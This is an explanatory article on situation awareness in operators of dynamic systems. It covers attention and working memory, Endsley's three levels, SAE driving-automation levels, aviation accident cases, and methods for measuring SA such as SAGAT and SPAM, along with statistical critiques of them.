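# Situation awareness in human operators of dynamic systems and the role of automaticity in maintaining it

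## Operators, attention and memory: the background

Situation awareness (SA) is an operator's up-to-date knowledge of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what will happen next. An operator is anyone who controls or oversees a machine or process, such as a driver, pilot, air traffic controller or technician in a power plant control room. The term is central to human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology. An operator who lacks SA may make sensible decisions based on information that is several minutes out of date.

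Experienced operators seem to keep this knowledge current with less effort than beginners. A common explanation is automaticity: after enough practice, people recognise and do many things quickly and with little attention, which should leave attention free for the rest of the situation. This explanation depends on facts about the systems people operate and the limits of human attention and memory.

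### Dynamic systems

A dynamic system, unlike a chess position, changes by itself while the operator decides what to do. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in each second the driver spends thinking, and the cars around it move too. An aircraft burns fuel, drifts with the wind and closes on other aircraft whether or not the crew is paying attention. In a power plant, temperatures and pressures keep rising or falling after a fault, and a correction may take minutes to have a visible effect.

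In a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the proceedings of a 1993 conference, the psychologist Richard Pew proposed that a new situation begins only when a change is large enough to alter what the operator needs to know and do. His examples are a forest fire that has crossed its firebreak, a power plant that passes from start-up to full power, and an autopilot that disengages. After any of these changes, the operator has to rebuild much of the knowledge that was adequate a moment earlier, while the system keeps changing.

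The quantity of information makes this harder. According to *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (Adams and Pew, 1990), a conventional airliner has up to 400 gauges and instruments. The crew handles several tasks at once, and the information for them arrives interleaved, so one task may become urgent just as signals about another come in. The importance of many signals is also not obvious. Pew notes that a radio message to another aircraft is usually irrelevant to a pilot, but it becomes relevant if that aircraft is nearby and the message describes conditions at the airport where the pilot is about to land. The pilot must listen to the message and relate it to the flight to judge whether it matters.

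### Attention

In *The Relation Between Attention and Memory*, Cowan, Bao and colleagues (2023) define attention as the mental processes that select and prioritise some information for further consideration, given the limits of human capability. They distinguish the scope of attention (how much a person can attend to at once) from its control (how its target is determined).

Attention can be directed by a person's goals, as when a driver checks the mirror before changing lane, or by a change in the surroundings, as when the driver looks up at the sound of a horn. Cowan and colleagues explain the second case by supposing that the brain maintains a model of the present environment, and that a stimulus at odds with this model draws attention. As a stimulus repeats, the model adapts and the stimulus draws less attention, an effect known as habituation. Habituation lets people work in noisy rooms,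 but it presumably also makes them less responsive to an alarm that has sounded many times for no reason.

Attention also varies in strength. Sleepiness lowers alertness, and a sudden signal raises it. Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean staying alert through a long, tedious task, which is much of the work of monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

For operators, the limit on scope is the more obvious difficulty. Adams and Pew say that people can consciously think about only one thing at a time. They cite experiments in which people had to divide or switch attention between two tasks as simple as detecting or recognising a signal, and could lose sensitivity or respond more slowly on either. Their claim applies to deliberate thought. Most drivers can steer and hold a conversation because steering needs very little deliberate thought from a practised driver on an easy road.

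### Working memory and long-term memory

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. Long-term memory holds what a person has learned over a lifetime, including particular events, general knowledge and procedures. Nelson Cowan has argued since 1988 that working memory is largely the currently active part of long-term memory, rather than a separate store. The focus of attention is a smaller region within that active part, and it contains whatever the person is thinking about.

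Cowan and colleagues estimate that the focus of attention can hold about three to five chunks, a chunk being an item or a group of items that the person treats as one. An air traffic control instruction containing a heading, an altitude, a speed and a radio frequency would nearly fill it. The active region around the focus can hold more, but its contents fade, generally in less than a minute if the person took them in poorly, and similar items interfere with one another.

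How long an item stays in memory depends heavily on how much attention it receives when it arrives. Cowan and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which people silently read a novel while spoken syllables sounded from time to time. When a light came on, they had to recall the latest syllable. Recall fell sharply as the delay grew from one second to ten. In another condition, the readers also had to listen for one particular syllable. They caught it only 60 per cent of the time, but even this limited attention was enough to keep their memory stable over the ten seconds. Cockpit warnings are very different from syllables, but the result suggests how an operator absorbed in one task could hear a message and have forgotten it ten seconds later.

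Cowan's model is one of several. Norris (2019) argues that short-term memory is a separate system, and other theorists propose separate stores for verbal and visual material. Still, the entry on working memory in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports broad agreement on the core features. The most relevant to the study of operators are working memory's small capacity and its constant exchange of information with long-term memory.

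Working memory holds only a handful of items, yet a pilot has to interpret each event in light of the aircraft's state, the weather, the procedures and everything that has happened on the flight so far. Adams and Pew call this a paradox. They use the older estimate of seven items, plus or minus two, but the problem is the same with newer estimates. They explain that laboratory tests of memory use separate and often meaningless items, whereas experience has linked the elements of a familiar situation. Perceiving one element also activates its usual associates, so when pilots see a well-known symptom, they recall its causes, its exceptions and the proper response.

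How easily people notice and interpret new information depends on what they are doing. Adams and Pew adapt a theory of reading comprehension by Sanford and Garrod, in which a few items are in "explicit focus" while the wider situation is in "implicit focus" and remains easy to retrieve. A pilot who is following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct angle of descent, will notice a deviation from it at once. The pilot will also notice a change in engine noise quickly, because it is part of the same landing. But the pilot will be unprepared for an unrelated radio message just before touchdown, because interpreting it requires knowledge that is not active and takes effort to retrieve.

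Adams and Pew illustrate the dangers with the crash of an airliner at Detroit Metropolitan Airport, which took off without its flaps set. By their account, the crew had begun the pre-flight checklist properly, but a call from air traffic control interrupted them before they reached the flaps. Other problems then took up their attention, and they did not go back to the list. They were unsure which taxiway to use, the runway direction had just changed, and they received weather and runway information only as they taxied. They had also been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can rob an aircraft of lift. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, the crew interpreted the symptoms as windshear and responded accordingly. The interruption had removed one item from working memory, and the warning had made the wrong explanation the easiest to retrieve. Analysis after the event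 cannot prove what was in the pilots' minds, but the sequence fits the theory well.

### Automaticity and automation

Practice reduces these demands on attention. In one classic experiment, people searched arrays of letters for members of a target set. The search took attention at first but became automatic after many trials with the same set. Automaticity is a property of human mental processes, unlike automation, in which a machine does all or part of a task that a person did before.

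The words "automaticity" and "automation" look alike, and the same task can involve either. A driver who holds a steady speed without thinking about the pedal shows automaticity, while one who switches on cruise control uses automation. Both drivers have one thing fewer to think about, but the first still controls the speed, while the second only checks that the machine is doing so. Everyday usage adds to the confusion, because an "automatic" gearbox is a piece of automation. In *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, Endsley and Jones (1997) treat automaticity as one of the individual factors that affect SA, and automation as one of the factors in the task and its environment.

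Adams and Pew write that a pilot may respond to a highly familiar pattern of information "with near automaticity", but must work out the meaning of a novel situation by slow and deliberate thought. They also discuss the "glass cockpits" of the newer airliners of the time, in which half a dozen screens replaced hundreds of gauges and computers took over many of the crew's functions. Pilots complained that these cockpits distanced them from the aircraft. One pilot explained that in the old cockpits "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on".

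### From fighter pilots to drivers

Such complaints helped to make SA a subject of research, but the idea is older than the glass cockpit. Military aviators recognised during the First World War that crews needed such a skill, and American fighter pilots who came back from Korea and Vietnam are said to have used the term. They regarded good SA as the decisive factor in air combat, where survival often depended on anticipating the opponent's next move. "Red Baron", a US Air Force study of the Vietnam War, found that many losses came when MiG-21 fighters attacked almost unseen from behind (NDU Press, 2020). The Air Force then took measures to improve its pilots' awareness.

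The term "situation awareness" (SA) had entered the technical literature by 1983, in work on cockpit displays, and the engineer Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1988. Endsley and Jones recall that research in the late 1980s and early 1990s dealt largely with fighter aircraft, but the 1993 conference whose proceedings Gilson and colleagues edited had sessions on flight decks, air traffic control, weather services, space operations and emergency management. Pew told the audience that SA had become "the Buzz-Word of the 90's", and said one reason was the allegation that automation was causing operators to lose it.

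The term SA was popular, but people did not agree on what it meant. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control consultant who spoke at the same conference, had collected definitions of SA as a skill, as a "sixth sense" and as a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings in light of the mission. He thought baby-sitting required SA too. The editors regretted that the theories lacked supporting data and that there was no agreement on how to measure SA. Researchers nevertheless extended the term to medicine, particularly anaesthesia and nursing, and to driving.

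### The levels of driving automation

Driving researchers usually describe how much of the task the car has taken over using a six-level scale from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE first issued the scale in 2014, and the current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). According to DIN, the German standards body, a successor has been in preparation since August 2023, but the levels remain in general use. The examples below come from one document that uses them, PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

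The scale divides driving into three parts: continuous control of steering and speed; watching the road, which includes detecting and responding to objects and events; and the fallback, which is taking charge when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

| SAE level | Who drives (steering and speed) | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
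| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Both of these at the same time |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Local driverless taxi |
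| 5: full automation | System | System | System | The same, everywhere and in all conditions |

These numbers are unrelated to Endsley's three levels of SA. They apply to the feature in use at a given moment rather than to the whole car, so one journey may include several levels.

The greatest change for the person comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver must watch continuously, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes this duty as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the person may stop supervising but must resume driving when the car signals a takeover request. SAE International also expects this person to notice some evident failures that trigger no request, such as a broken suspension component. At Level 4 the person may be asleep. If nobody takes over when the motorway ends, the car brings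 itself to a safe stop.

The human fallback can be outside the vehicle. SAE International provides for a remote driver, who operates the car from elsewhere, and a remote person who is ready to take over from a Level 3 system. For driverless vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, it also provides for a remote assistant, who can give the vehicle information or advice without steering it.

The design of the system determines these roles, whatever the person actually does. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver", even while neglecting it. The scale therefore specifies what a person should attend to at each level, but does not address whether people can sustain that attention.

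## Situation awareness and its three levels

Endsley's 1988 definition divides SA into three kinds of knowledge that an operator has at a given moment, which she calls levels. Level 1 SA is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within a "volume of time ...", Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". She thought that most earlier definitions did not carry over from one occupation to another, and she wanted one that would suit a factory or a power station as well as a cockpit. The US National Academies later described hers as perhaps the most succinct of the many definitions of SA.

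### What the definition covers

The elements are the things an operator has to know about, and they differ from job to job. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley listed dozens for an aircraft, including terrain, other traffic, altitude, heading, fuel, icing, radio settings and, for a military pilot, an opponent's capabilities and intentions. The operator of an automated factory needs to know about machines, parts and backlogs instead. In her chapter of the proceedings that Gilson and colleagues edited, Endsley accepts that nobody can specify the elements once for every field, so researchers have to work them out for each type of system. Someone must therefore decide what a particular operator ought to know before using the definition to judge whether that operator has SA.

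The phrase "volume of time and space" limits SA to the part of the world that matters for the current task, so the limits change with the task. A fighter pilot facing one opponent may need to follow everything within a few kilometres, and then a much larger region when planning the route home. In a power plant the limits depend on function, so an operator who turns from the turbine to the cooling system has to know about a different set of components. The time involved also includes the past. A controller can see an aircraft's position with one glance at a radar screen, but has to watch for longer to learn whether it is turning or climbing. Endsley's chapter therefore describes SA as knowledge that people hold at a given moment but usually build up over a period.

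Endsley uses "meaning" to refer to significance for the operator's goals. A low-fuel light matters little to a pilot who is about to touch down, but it matters a great deal if air traffic control has just told the pilot to circle and wait.

How far ahead an operator needs to foresee depends on the process. A driver mostly needs to foresee the next few seconds, while a factory operator scheduling work around a bottleneck may need to foresee the rest of the day. *Situation awareness*, an introductory web page from Human Factors 101, includes in SA an understanding of how much time remains before something happens or someone has to act.

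*Situation Awareness*, a summary of Endsley's model, restricts the term SA to changing information, which tells a person when more permanent knowledge applies. For example, a driver's SA includes the fact that a bus has just stopped on the street, but not the general knowledge that passengers get off buses. In a commentary on Endsley's work, also titled *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) draws a related distinction between long-term memory and working memory and connects it with how fast the information changes.

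### The three levels in one example

Level 1 SA is awareness of the state, characteristics and movement of the relevant elements. At this level, a controller knows each aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and a doctor has noticed the patient's rash.

At Level 2 the operator combines these separate facts and grasps their significance. The doctor recognises the rash as shingles. A military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place infers something about their intentions. A power plant operator combines readings from many instruments to work out which component is not behaving as expected. According to Endsley, a novice may perceive as much as an expert and still understand far less.

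Level 3 is the ability to predict what the elements will do next, at least in the very near term. The doctor can give a prognosis, and the controller can tell which runways will be free and which aircraft are on converging paths.

All three levels can occur within a second or two of ordinary driving. Suppose a driver is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a bus at a stop. The driver sees that the bus is stationary and the oncoming lane is busy. The driver also sees, beneath the bus, a pair of feet on the far side moving towards the front. On their own, these observations are Level 1 SA.

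The driver then understands that the feet belong to someone who has probably just got off and may cross the road in front of the bus, which hides the person and the car from each other. Since the driver wants to avoid hitting anyone, he or she now recognises the feet as a sign of a hazard (Level 2 SA). At walking pace, the person will be in the driver's lane within two seconds. The car covers about 28 metres in that time, so if the front of the bus is roughly 28 metres away, the car and pedestrian will reach the same spot at the same time. That expectation is Level 3 SA, and it gives the driver a reason to brake before the person enters the lane.

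A person can stop at any of these levels. A small child in the passenger seat might see the feet and think nothing of them. A learner might realise that somebody is behind the bus but not work out how soon that person will appear. Projection puts a particular strain on working memory, which holds only three to five chunks. Endsley's chapter cites earlier work by Wickens, who pointed out that a person making a prediction has to keep in mind the present conditions, the future conditions, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the outcome. In 2015, Wickens again emphasised the importance and the challenges of Level 3 SA.

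### How an operator builds situation awareness

Endsley calls her account of how people reach SA a framework model, meaning that it describes the phenomenon and combines findings from several areas of psychology. It sets out which mental processes influence which others but has no equations to predict how much SA a given person will have.

The process often begins with a goal. The driver approaching the bus wants to get home without hitting anybody, and this goal determines which mental model the driver uses. A mental model is lasting knowledge of how something works, in this case how people and vehicles behave around bus stops. The driver uses it to decide where to look, such as at the bus's indicator, the road just in front of the bus, and the gap beneath it. The cues the driver perceives there fill in a situation model, which represents this street at this moment and is the driver's SA.

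The driver also uses the mental model to fill in what is not visible: that feet imply a whole person, that a person beside a stopped bus may be about to cross, and roughly how fast people walk. An experienced driver may understand the situation at once by matching the scene to a remembered type of situation. The driver then compares the expected course of events with the goal. If they conflict, the driver acts and may also change goals, from getting home on time to avoiding a collision. With the new goal, the driver draws on other knowledge, such as how the car behaves under hard braking, and looks at other places, such as the mirror.

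Endsley and Jones call this goal-driven processing, because people's aims and plans determine what they look for and how they interpret it. In data-driven processing, the surroundings direct attention instead. Before people attend to any one object, their senses register simple properties such as colour, movement and basic shape across the whole scene at once. Whatever stands out then receives closer attention. For example, a ball that rolls into the road will catch the eye of a driver who was not looking for one, and the driver may recognise that a child could follow.

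Operators have to alternate between goal-driven and data-driven processing. Goal-driven processing is efficient because the operator looks for the information the task requires and ignores the rest. Data-driven processing lets the operator notice that a plan no longer works or that another goal has become more urgent. According to Endsley and Jones, people who only react to whatever stands out become overloaded and make poor progress towards their goals, while those who only pursue their current goal miss information that should have made them change it.

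Endsley's account of an airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows the danger of pursuing one goal for too long. The crew had accepted a late change of runway and needed to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart identified Rozo by the letter R, but in the database of the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route, R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá. When the crew entered the letter, the aircraft turned away from Cali. While it continued to descend among mountains, the crew took more than a minute to notice the turn, spent several minutes trying to find out what had happened, and then turned back towards the correct course.

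According to Endsley, the pilots were aware of their altitude, but nothing indicated that they knew how close they were to the terrain. They had the Level 1 fact without the Level 2 understanding of it. Their display clearly showed the route across the ground but not the height of the terrain. It supported their goal of getting back on course, but gave them no cue that might have activated a more urgent goal. A ground proximity alarm eventually provided that cue, too late for the crew to save the aircraft.

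### Expectations

Expectations make perception faster. Endsley's chapter lists experiments in which people perceived an item more easily when they knew its location, colour or form beforehand. At work, people learn through repetition which information matters most and how often it changes, so a pilot need not check the fuel as often as the airspeed. Briefings and rehearsals have a similar effect. Endsley and Jones note that simulating a particular mission creates strong expectations, which guide the crew's attention and interpretation during the mission.

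Expectations can also fill gaps in information. A pilot who has identified the type of an approaching aircraft can assume its usual speed and manoeuvrability without observing them. Endsley and Jones call these assumptions default values and consider them one of the main reasons experts can make good decisions with incomplete information. A novice who lacks reasonable defaults has more trouble when data are missing.

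Expectations can bias what operators perceive. Endsley and Jones report that crews process information faster when it agrees with their expectations and are more likely to make an error when it does not. A pilot who is cleared to the same altitude every morning may hear that altitude even when the controller gives a different one. The windshear warning before the Detroit crash may have biased the crew in this way.

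The speed and the bias that expectations produce both come from using past experience in place of present evidence, so operators cannot keep one and discard the other. Whether an expectation helps on balance depends on how often it is correct and how serious the exceptions are. A driver who has passed the same bus stop 200 times without meeting a pedestrian has good reason to expect an empty road, and may therefore fail to look under the bus.

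### Assessment, decisions, performance and workload

People often use "SA" loosely for anything that goes on in an operator's head. Several related concepts are also easy to confuse with it, but each can vary independently of SA.

Situation assessment is the process of gathering and interpreting information, and SA is the knowledge that results. An operator can put much effort into assessment and gain little SA. The Cali crew spent minutes investigating their position and still did not understand their height above the ground. By contrast, a controller who takes over from a colleague after a good briefing has considerable SA, having done very little assessment.

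SA also differs from decision making. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard, because the crew believed that a hostile aircraft was approaching. Endsley attributes this belief to confusing identification signals and a lack of direct information about changes in the aircraft's altitude. She argues that the error was in the crew's SA rather than their decision, since they followed the rule to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. Her argument takes that rule for granted, and one could reply that adopting a rule that allows a missile launch on a doubtful identification was itself a poor decision, though not necessarily the crew's.

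Operators with good SA can also make poor decisions. A driver who knows exactly when the pedestrian will step out may accelerate in the hope of getting past first. Operators also differ in how much they trust their own SA. Endsley and Jones point out that this confidence strongly affects what people do with their SA, so two drivers who both suspect that someone is behind the bus may act differently because one is surer of it. Wickens makes the distinction between SA and choice or action one of his three main topics.

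An operator can perform well without SA or fail despite having it. A driver who never noticed the pedestrian's feet will pass the bus safely if the pedestrian happens to wait, and a pilot may understand that both engines have failed but still be unable to reach a runway. Endsley places SA before decision making, which in turn precedes performance, and skill, equipment and luck can alter the outcome at each step. People with better SA should perform better over many trials, but a single success or failure is weak evidence of what the operator knew.

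Workload is the amount of mental and physical effort that a task demands. It can damage SA when it exceeds a person's capacity, but low workload does not ensure high SA. Pilots remembered having good SA in the older airliner cockpits despite the heavy workload. A driver on an empty motorway at night may have almost nothing to do and still fail to notice that the speed limit has changed.

### Errors at each level

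Investigators can also use the three levels to classify mistakes. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's scheme, which divides SA errors into ten types. The bus stop provides an example of each.

| Level | Type of error | Example at the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1: perception | The information was not available | A parked van blocks the view beneath the bus |
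| 1: perception | The information was hard to detect | Dark shoes on a wet road at night |
| 1: perception | The person did not monitor or observe it | The driver is looking at the navigation screen |
| 1: perception | The person misperceived it | The driver takes the feet for a bag on the pavement |
| 1: perception | The person forgot it | The driver sees the feet, checks the mirror and forgets them |
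| 2: comprehension | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The driver does not know that passengers may cross in front of a bus |
| 2: comprehension | The wrong mental model | The driver thinks that the bus has broken down and is empty |
| 2: comprehension | Too much reliance on default values | The driver assumes that this passenger will wait, as most do |
| 3: projection | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The driver cannot judge how soon the person will appear |
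| 3: projection | Extending the current trend too far | The driver expects someone walking beside the bus to keep going straight |

In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, Debra Jones and Endsley (1996) applied this kind of scheme to reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation staff in the United States can report incidents in confidence. They classified 76 per cent of the SA errors as failures of perception (Level 1), about 20 per cent as failures of comprehension (Level 2) and about 4 per cent as failures of projection (Level 3). In 35 per cent of all the errors, and nearly half of those at Level 1, the information was available but the person did not attend to it. In those cases, the operator would have gained little from more information on the display.

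Other reviews also give SA a large role in accidents. Endsley's talk cites a study of 175 military aviation mishaps in which SA was the leading causal factor. It also cites her own review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which found that SA was a major factor in 88 per cent of those associated with human error. Endsley and Jones give a narrower figure from airline accident reports, attributing 31 per cent of the accidents involving pilot error to problems of attention in acquiring data and the poor SA that resulted. These percentages are not comparable with one another or with those of Jones and Endsley, because the reviewers sometimes counted whole accidents and sometimes individual errors within incidents.

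Such reports are valuable evidence because they come from people doing their jobs, with consequences that no laboratory would permit, and they show that trained crews overlook information directly in front of them. In an accident investigation, the flight recorder may also show what the instruments displayed and when the crew reacted. The anaesthesia study suggests that investigators can use the same categories well outside aviation.

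Incident reports are much weaker evidence of how often each type of error occurs. People can report only the incidents they noticed, and in a voluntary system they choose which of those to report. Nobody reports the many times a pilot failed to check an instrument and nothing went wrong. Without a count of those times, one cannot calculate how dangerous a missed check is.

The small share of Level 3 errors does not show that pilots are good at projection. A crew that never noticed a reading could not misinterpret it or base a false prediction on it, so each failure of perception removes an opportunity for the other kinds of error. Failures of perception are probably also easier to identify afterwards. An investigator can establish that a warning light was on, but has to infer what a pilot expected to happen in the next minute, often from the pilot's own recollection.

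Hindsight is a further difficulty, because once investigators know that an aircraft hit a mountain, the height of the terrain is plainly the element that mattered, though before the crash it was one of dozens. Almost any human error also involves someone not knowing something, so a high percentage of errors attributed to poor SA may partly reflect how broad the concept is. Critics have made this charge of circularity against SA in general.

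### Whether the levels form a sequence

People do not always perceive first, then comprehend, then project. Projection can come before perception. For example, a driver who knows that a nearby school has just closed for the day expects children to run across the road, and so looks for feet under the bus. Some critics, however, understand the model as a strict sequence in which a person finishes each step before starting the next.

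Endsley's 2015 paper *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* reviewed the criticisms of the model and concluded that they rest on misunderstandings. Wickens agreed with her about the fallacies she identified. She answered the charge that the levels form a rigid sequence by arguing that a person can start from a higher level and search downward. Someone who already understands the general situation can assume default values for elements not yet perceived, and can also look for those elements. For example, a doctor who suspects shingles from the patient's description of the pain examines the skin for a rash. In her view, the levels ascend in quality, so a person who understands what is happening has better SA than one who only reads the figures off a screen, regardless of which level came first.

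Endsley's early wording gave the critics some grounds. In her chapter in the 1993 conference proceedings, she wrote of "three hierarchical phases" and called perception "the first step". But she also explained there that operators draw on memory to direct their attention to what they expect or need, so the downward search was part of the model long before the dispute.

Her reply weakens some predictions that one might draw from the model. If the levels had to occur in order, an operator with poor perception could never project well. But if default values can stand in for missing observations, a driver may correctly anticipate a pedestrian before seeing any sign of one.

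It also complicates the error statistics. Under the classification, a driver who does not look beneath the bus has made a Level 1 error of the type that accounted for 35 per cent of the errors in Jones and Endsley's sample. The driver may simply be distracted, may never have learned that feet under a bus predict anything, or may feel certain that nobody is there. In the last two cases, the perceptual error began with a gap in the driver's mental model or a false expectation, and a warning to pay more attention would not tell the driver where to look.

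## Measuring situation awareness, and the dispute over what it explains

The error counts in accident and incident reviews come from investigators who already knew that something had gone wrong, so the counts are open to an objection that the psychologist John Flach raised in 1995 in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*. Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian who has stepped out from behind a bus, and an investigator says it happened because the driver had lost SA. The investigator's only evidence that the driver had lost SA is the collision itself, so the explanation is circular.

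Flach warned that such reasoning presents SA "as the cause of itself", and he called SA "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when it is treated as a cause. He accepted it as a description of something worth studying, and thought it could lead researchers to ask how a system's design affects its performance.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring what the driver knows before the outcome and independently of it. A researcher could stop 100 drivers in a simulator shortly before the pedestrian appears, ask them who is near the bus, and then let the drive continue. If the drivers who knew about the pedestrian collide as often as those who did not, a lack of SA does not explain the collisions. The reply to Flach therefore depends on measuring SA separately from performance and on how well those measurements predict performance.

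### Freezing the simulation

Researchers have at least 38 tools for measuring SA. The best known is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher first works out what the operator needs to know and writes questions about it, usually covering all three levels of SA. The participant then performs a simulated task until the researcher freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The participant answers the questions from memory, and the task resumes. The researcher later marks each answer against the simulator's record of that moment, allowing some tolerance for quantities such as speed.

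Here is how one driver might score if the freeze came on the approach to the bus.

| Level | Question | Truth | Driver's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How fast were you going? | 50 km/h (5 either way accepted) | 53 km/h | 1 |
| 1 | Where were there pedestrians? | On the pavement and behind the bus | On the pavement | 0 |
| 2 | Was it safe to move into the oncoming lane? | No | No | 1 |
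| 2 | What was the greatest hazard to you? | The person behind the bus | An oncoming van | 0 |
| 3 | What will the bus do in the next five seconds? | Stay where it is | Pull out | 0 |
| 3 | Will anyone step into your lane in the next three seconds? | Yes | No | 0 |

The driver scores two out of six, or 33 per cent. One of the correct answers was to a yes-or-no question, so it may have been a guess. A single score is not very informative, so researchers collect many, from several freezes and many participants. The individual questions are often more useful than the total. If 36 of 40 drivers know their speed but only 12 know about the person behind the bus, a designer can see what kind of information a new display should provide, and can test whether more drivers know about the person when they use it.

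The most common criticism is that SAGAT tests memory. Answering six questions may take a minute, and in the experiment that Cowan and colleagues described, people forgot poorly attended spoken syllables within ten seconds. A driver may know about the pedestrian when the screen goes blank but forget by the last question. The freeze may also change what it measures, because a question about pedestrians could prompt the driver to look for them once the task resumes.

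The answers scored as correct are also open to question. In *State-of-Science*, a review of the rival theories, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues point out that experts tend to hold simpler pictures of a situation than one might expect, because they combine details into larger patterns. They also doubt that there is always one correct picture, since different pictures may support equally good performance. An experienced driver who has registered "people getting off a bus" might do worse on a question about the number of pedestrians than a novice who counted them.

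For the study of automaticity, SAGAT's most important limitation is that it captures only what people can report when the simulation freezes. A practised driver may have eased off the accelerator near a bus without forming a thought they could recall once the screen went blank. SAGAT would then score the driver as unaware of the bus, even though it had already affected the car's speed. Researchers can recover part of what the questions miss by also recording steering and braking, but those are measures of performance, which SAGAT is supposed to keep separate from situation awareness.

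### Questions during the task, ratings and eye movements

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze by questioning operators while they work with all their displays visible. A controller, for example, is signaled that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and then answers as quickly as possible. A fast, correct answer indicates good SA, whether the controller remembered the fact or knew where to find it. Counting both seems fair to operators who work with their displays in front of them. The delay before the controller accepts the question is a separate indication of workload.

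But the questions give controllers a second task. Busy controllers put off answering, so the moments when SA is most at risk may be missing from the data. Controllers can also answer faster by being less careful, which makes response times hard to compare. A slow answer may mean that the controller did not know where to look, or only that an aircraft needed attention first.

Self-ratings are easier to collect, and researchers can use them after real work as well as simulations. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and available attention, so it falls when the work becomes more demanding, even if the person's understanding is unchanged. A more basic problem is that people who have missed something usually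 do not know it. The driver who never saw the feet under the bus might honestly report excellent SA. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* that such ratings may reflect confidence rather than SA.

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long, without interrupting the task. It can show that the driver never looked beneath the bus, which is strong evidence that the driver did not see the feet. A recorded look beneath the bus would be weaker evidence that the driver did see them, because people can look straight at an object without taking it in. People can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without turning their eyes to it. Eye movements reveal little about comprehension or projection.

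Some researchers hope to replace the questions with recordings of brain activity. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, recorded electrical activity at the scalp in 29 people, and changes in blood oxygen in the brain in 24, while they performed a complex task or monitored automation. The researchers looked for a physiological measure because SAGAT's freezes limit its use in real settings. Any such signal still has to be checked against another measure of what the person knows, so the older methods will remain necessary for a while.

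### How well the measures detect differences

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the largest comparison of SAGAT with SPAM and covers 243 studies. Endsley reported a sensitivity of 94 per cent for SAGAT, 64 per cent for SPAM, and 73 per cent for real-time probes, a related technique that builds questions into the task. She also found that SPAM interfered with the task in 40 per cent of the studies she examined for interference, whereas SAGAT neither disturbed performance nor relied too much on memory.

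Sensitivity here means the ability to detect a difference in SA that researchers expected, for example between trained and untrained people. The 94 per cent figure is not the share of SAGAT answers that reflect what a person knew.

Endsley's way of counting also tends to produce high figures. According to *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), she counted a study as showing sensitivity if at least one of its results was statistically significant, so a study with one significant result in ten counted the same as a study with ten. A result is conventionally significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. If a researcher tests ten unrelated questions separately and there is no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is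 still about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Many of the differences Endsley counted are no doubt real, though, and she applied the same rule to SPAM, so SAGAT may well be the more sensitive of the two.

Bakdash and colleagues have a similar objection to her finding that SAGAT is not intrusive. She relied on studies that found no significant disturbance, but a small study can easily miss a real one.

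### How well situation awareness predicts performance

Endsley found SAGAT and SPAM equally predictive of performance. She reported average correlations (r) between SA scores and performance of 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM, and 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

These averages left out every result that was not significant or close to it. Her reason was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". That is true, since a driver's knowledge of the fuel level should not predict how well the driver stays in lane. But she used the results themselves to decide which knowledge was relevant. The typical study had 24 participants, and with so few, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to pass even her looser threshold. The average of the correlations that pass will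 be high even if the true correlation is low.

Bakdash and colleagues restored the missing results from 38 of the 46 papers. The filter would have excluded 124 of the 241 correlations. The average across all 241 was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results. Even 0.29 may be too high, since 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further tests without giving usable figures, usually because the result was not significant.

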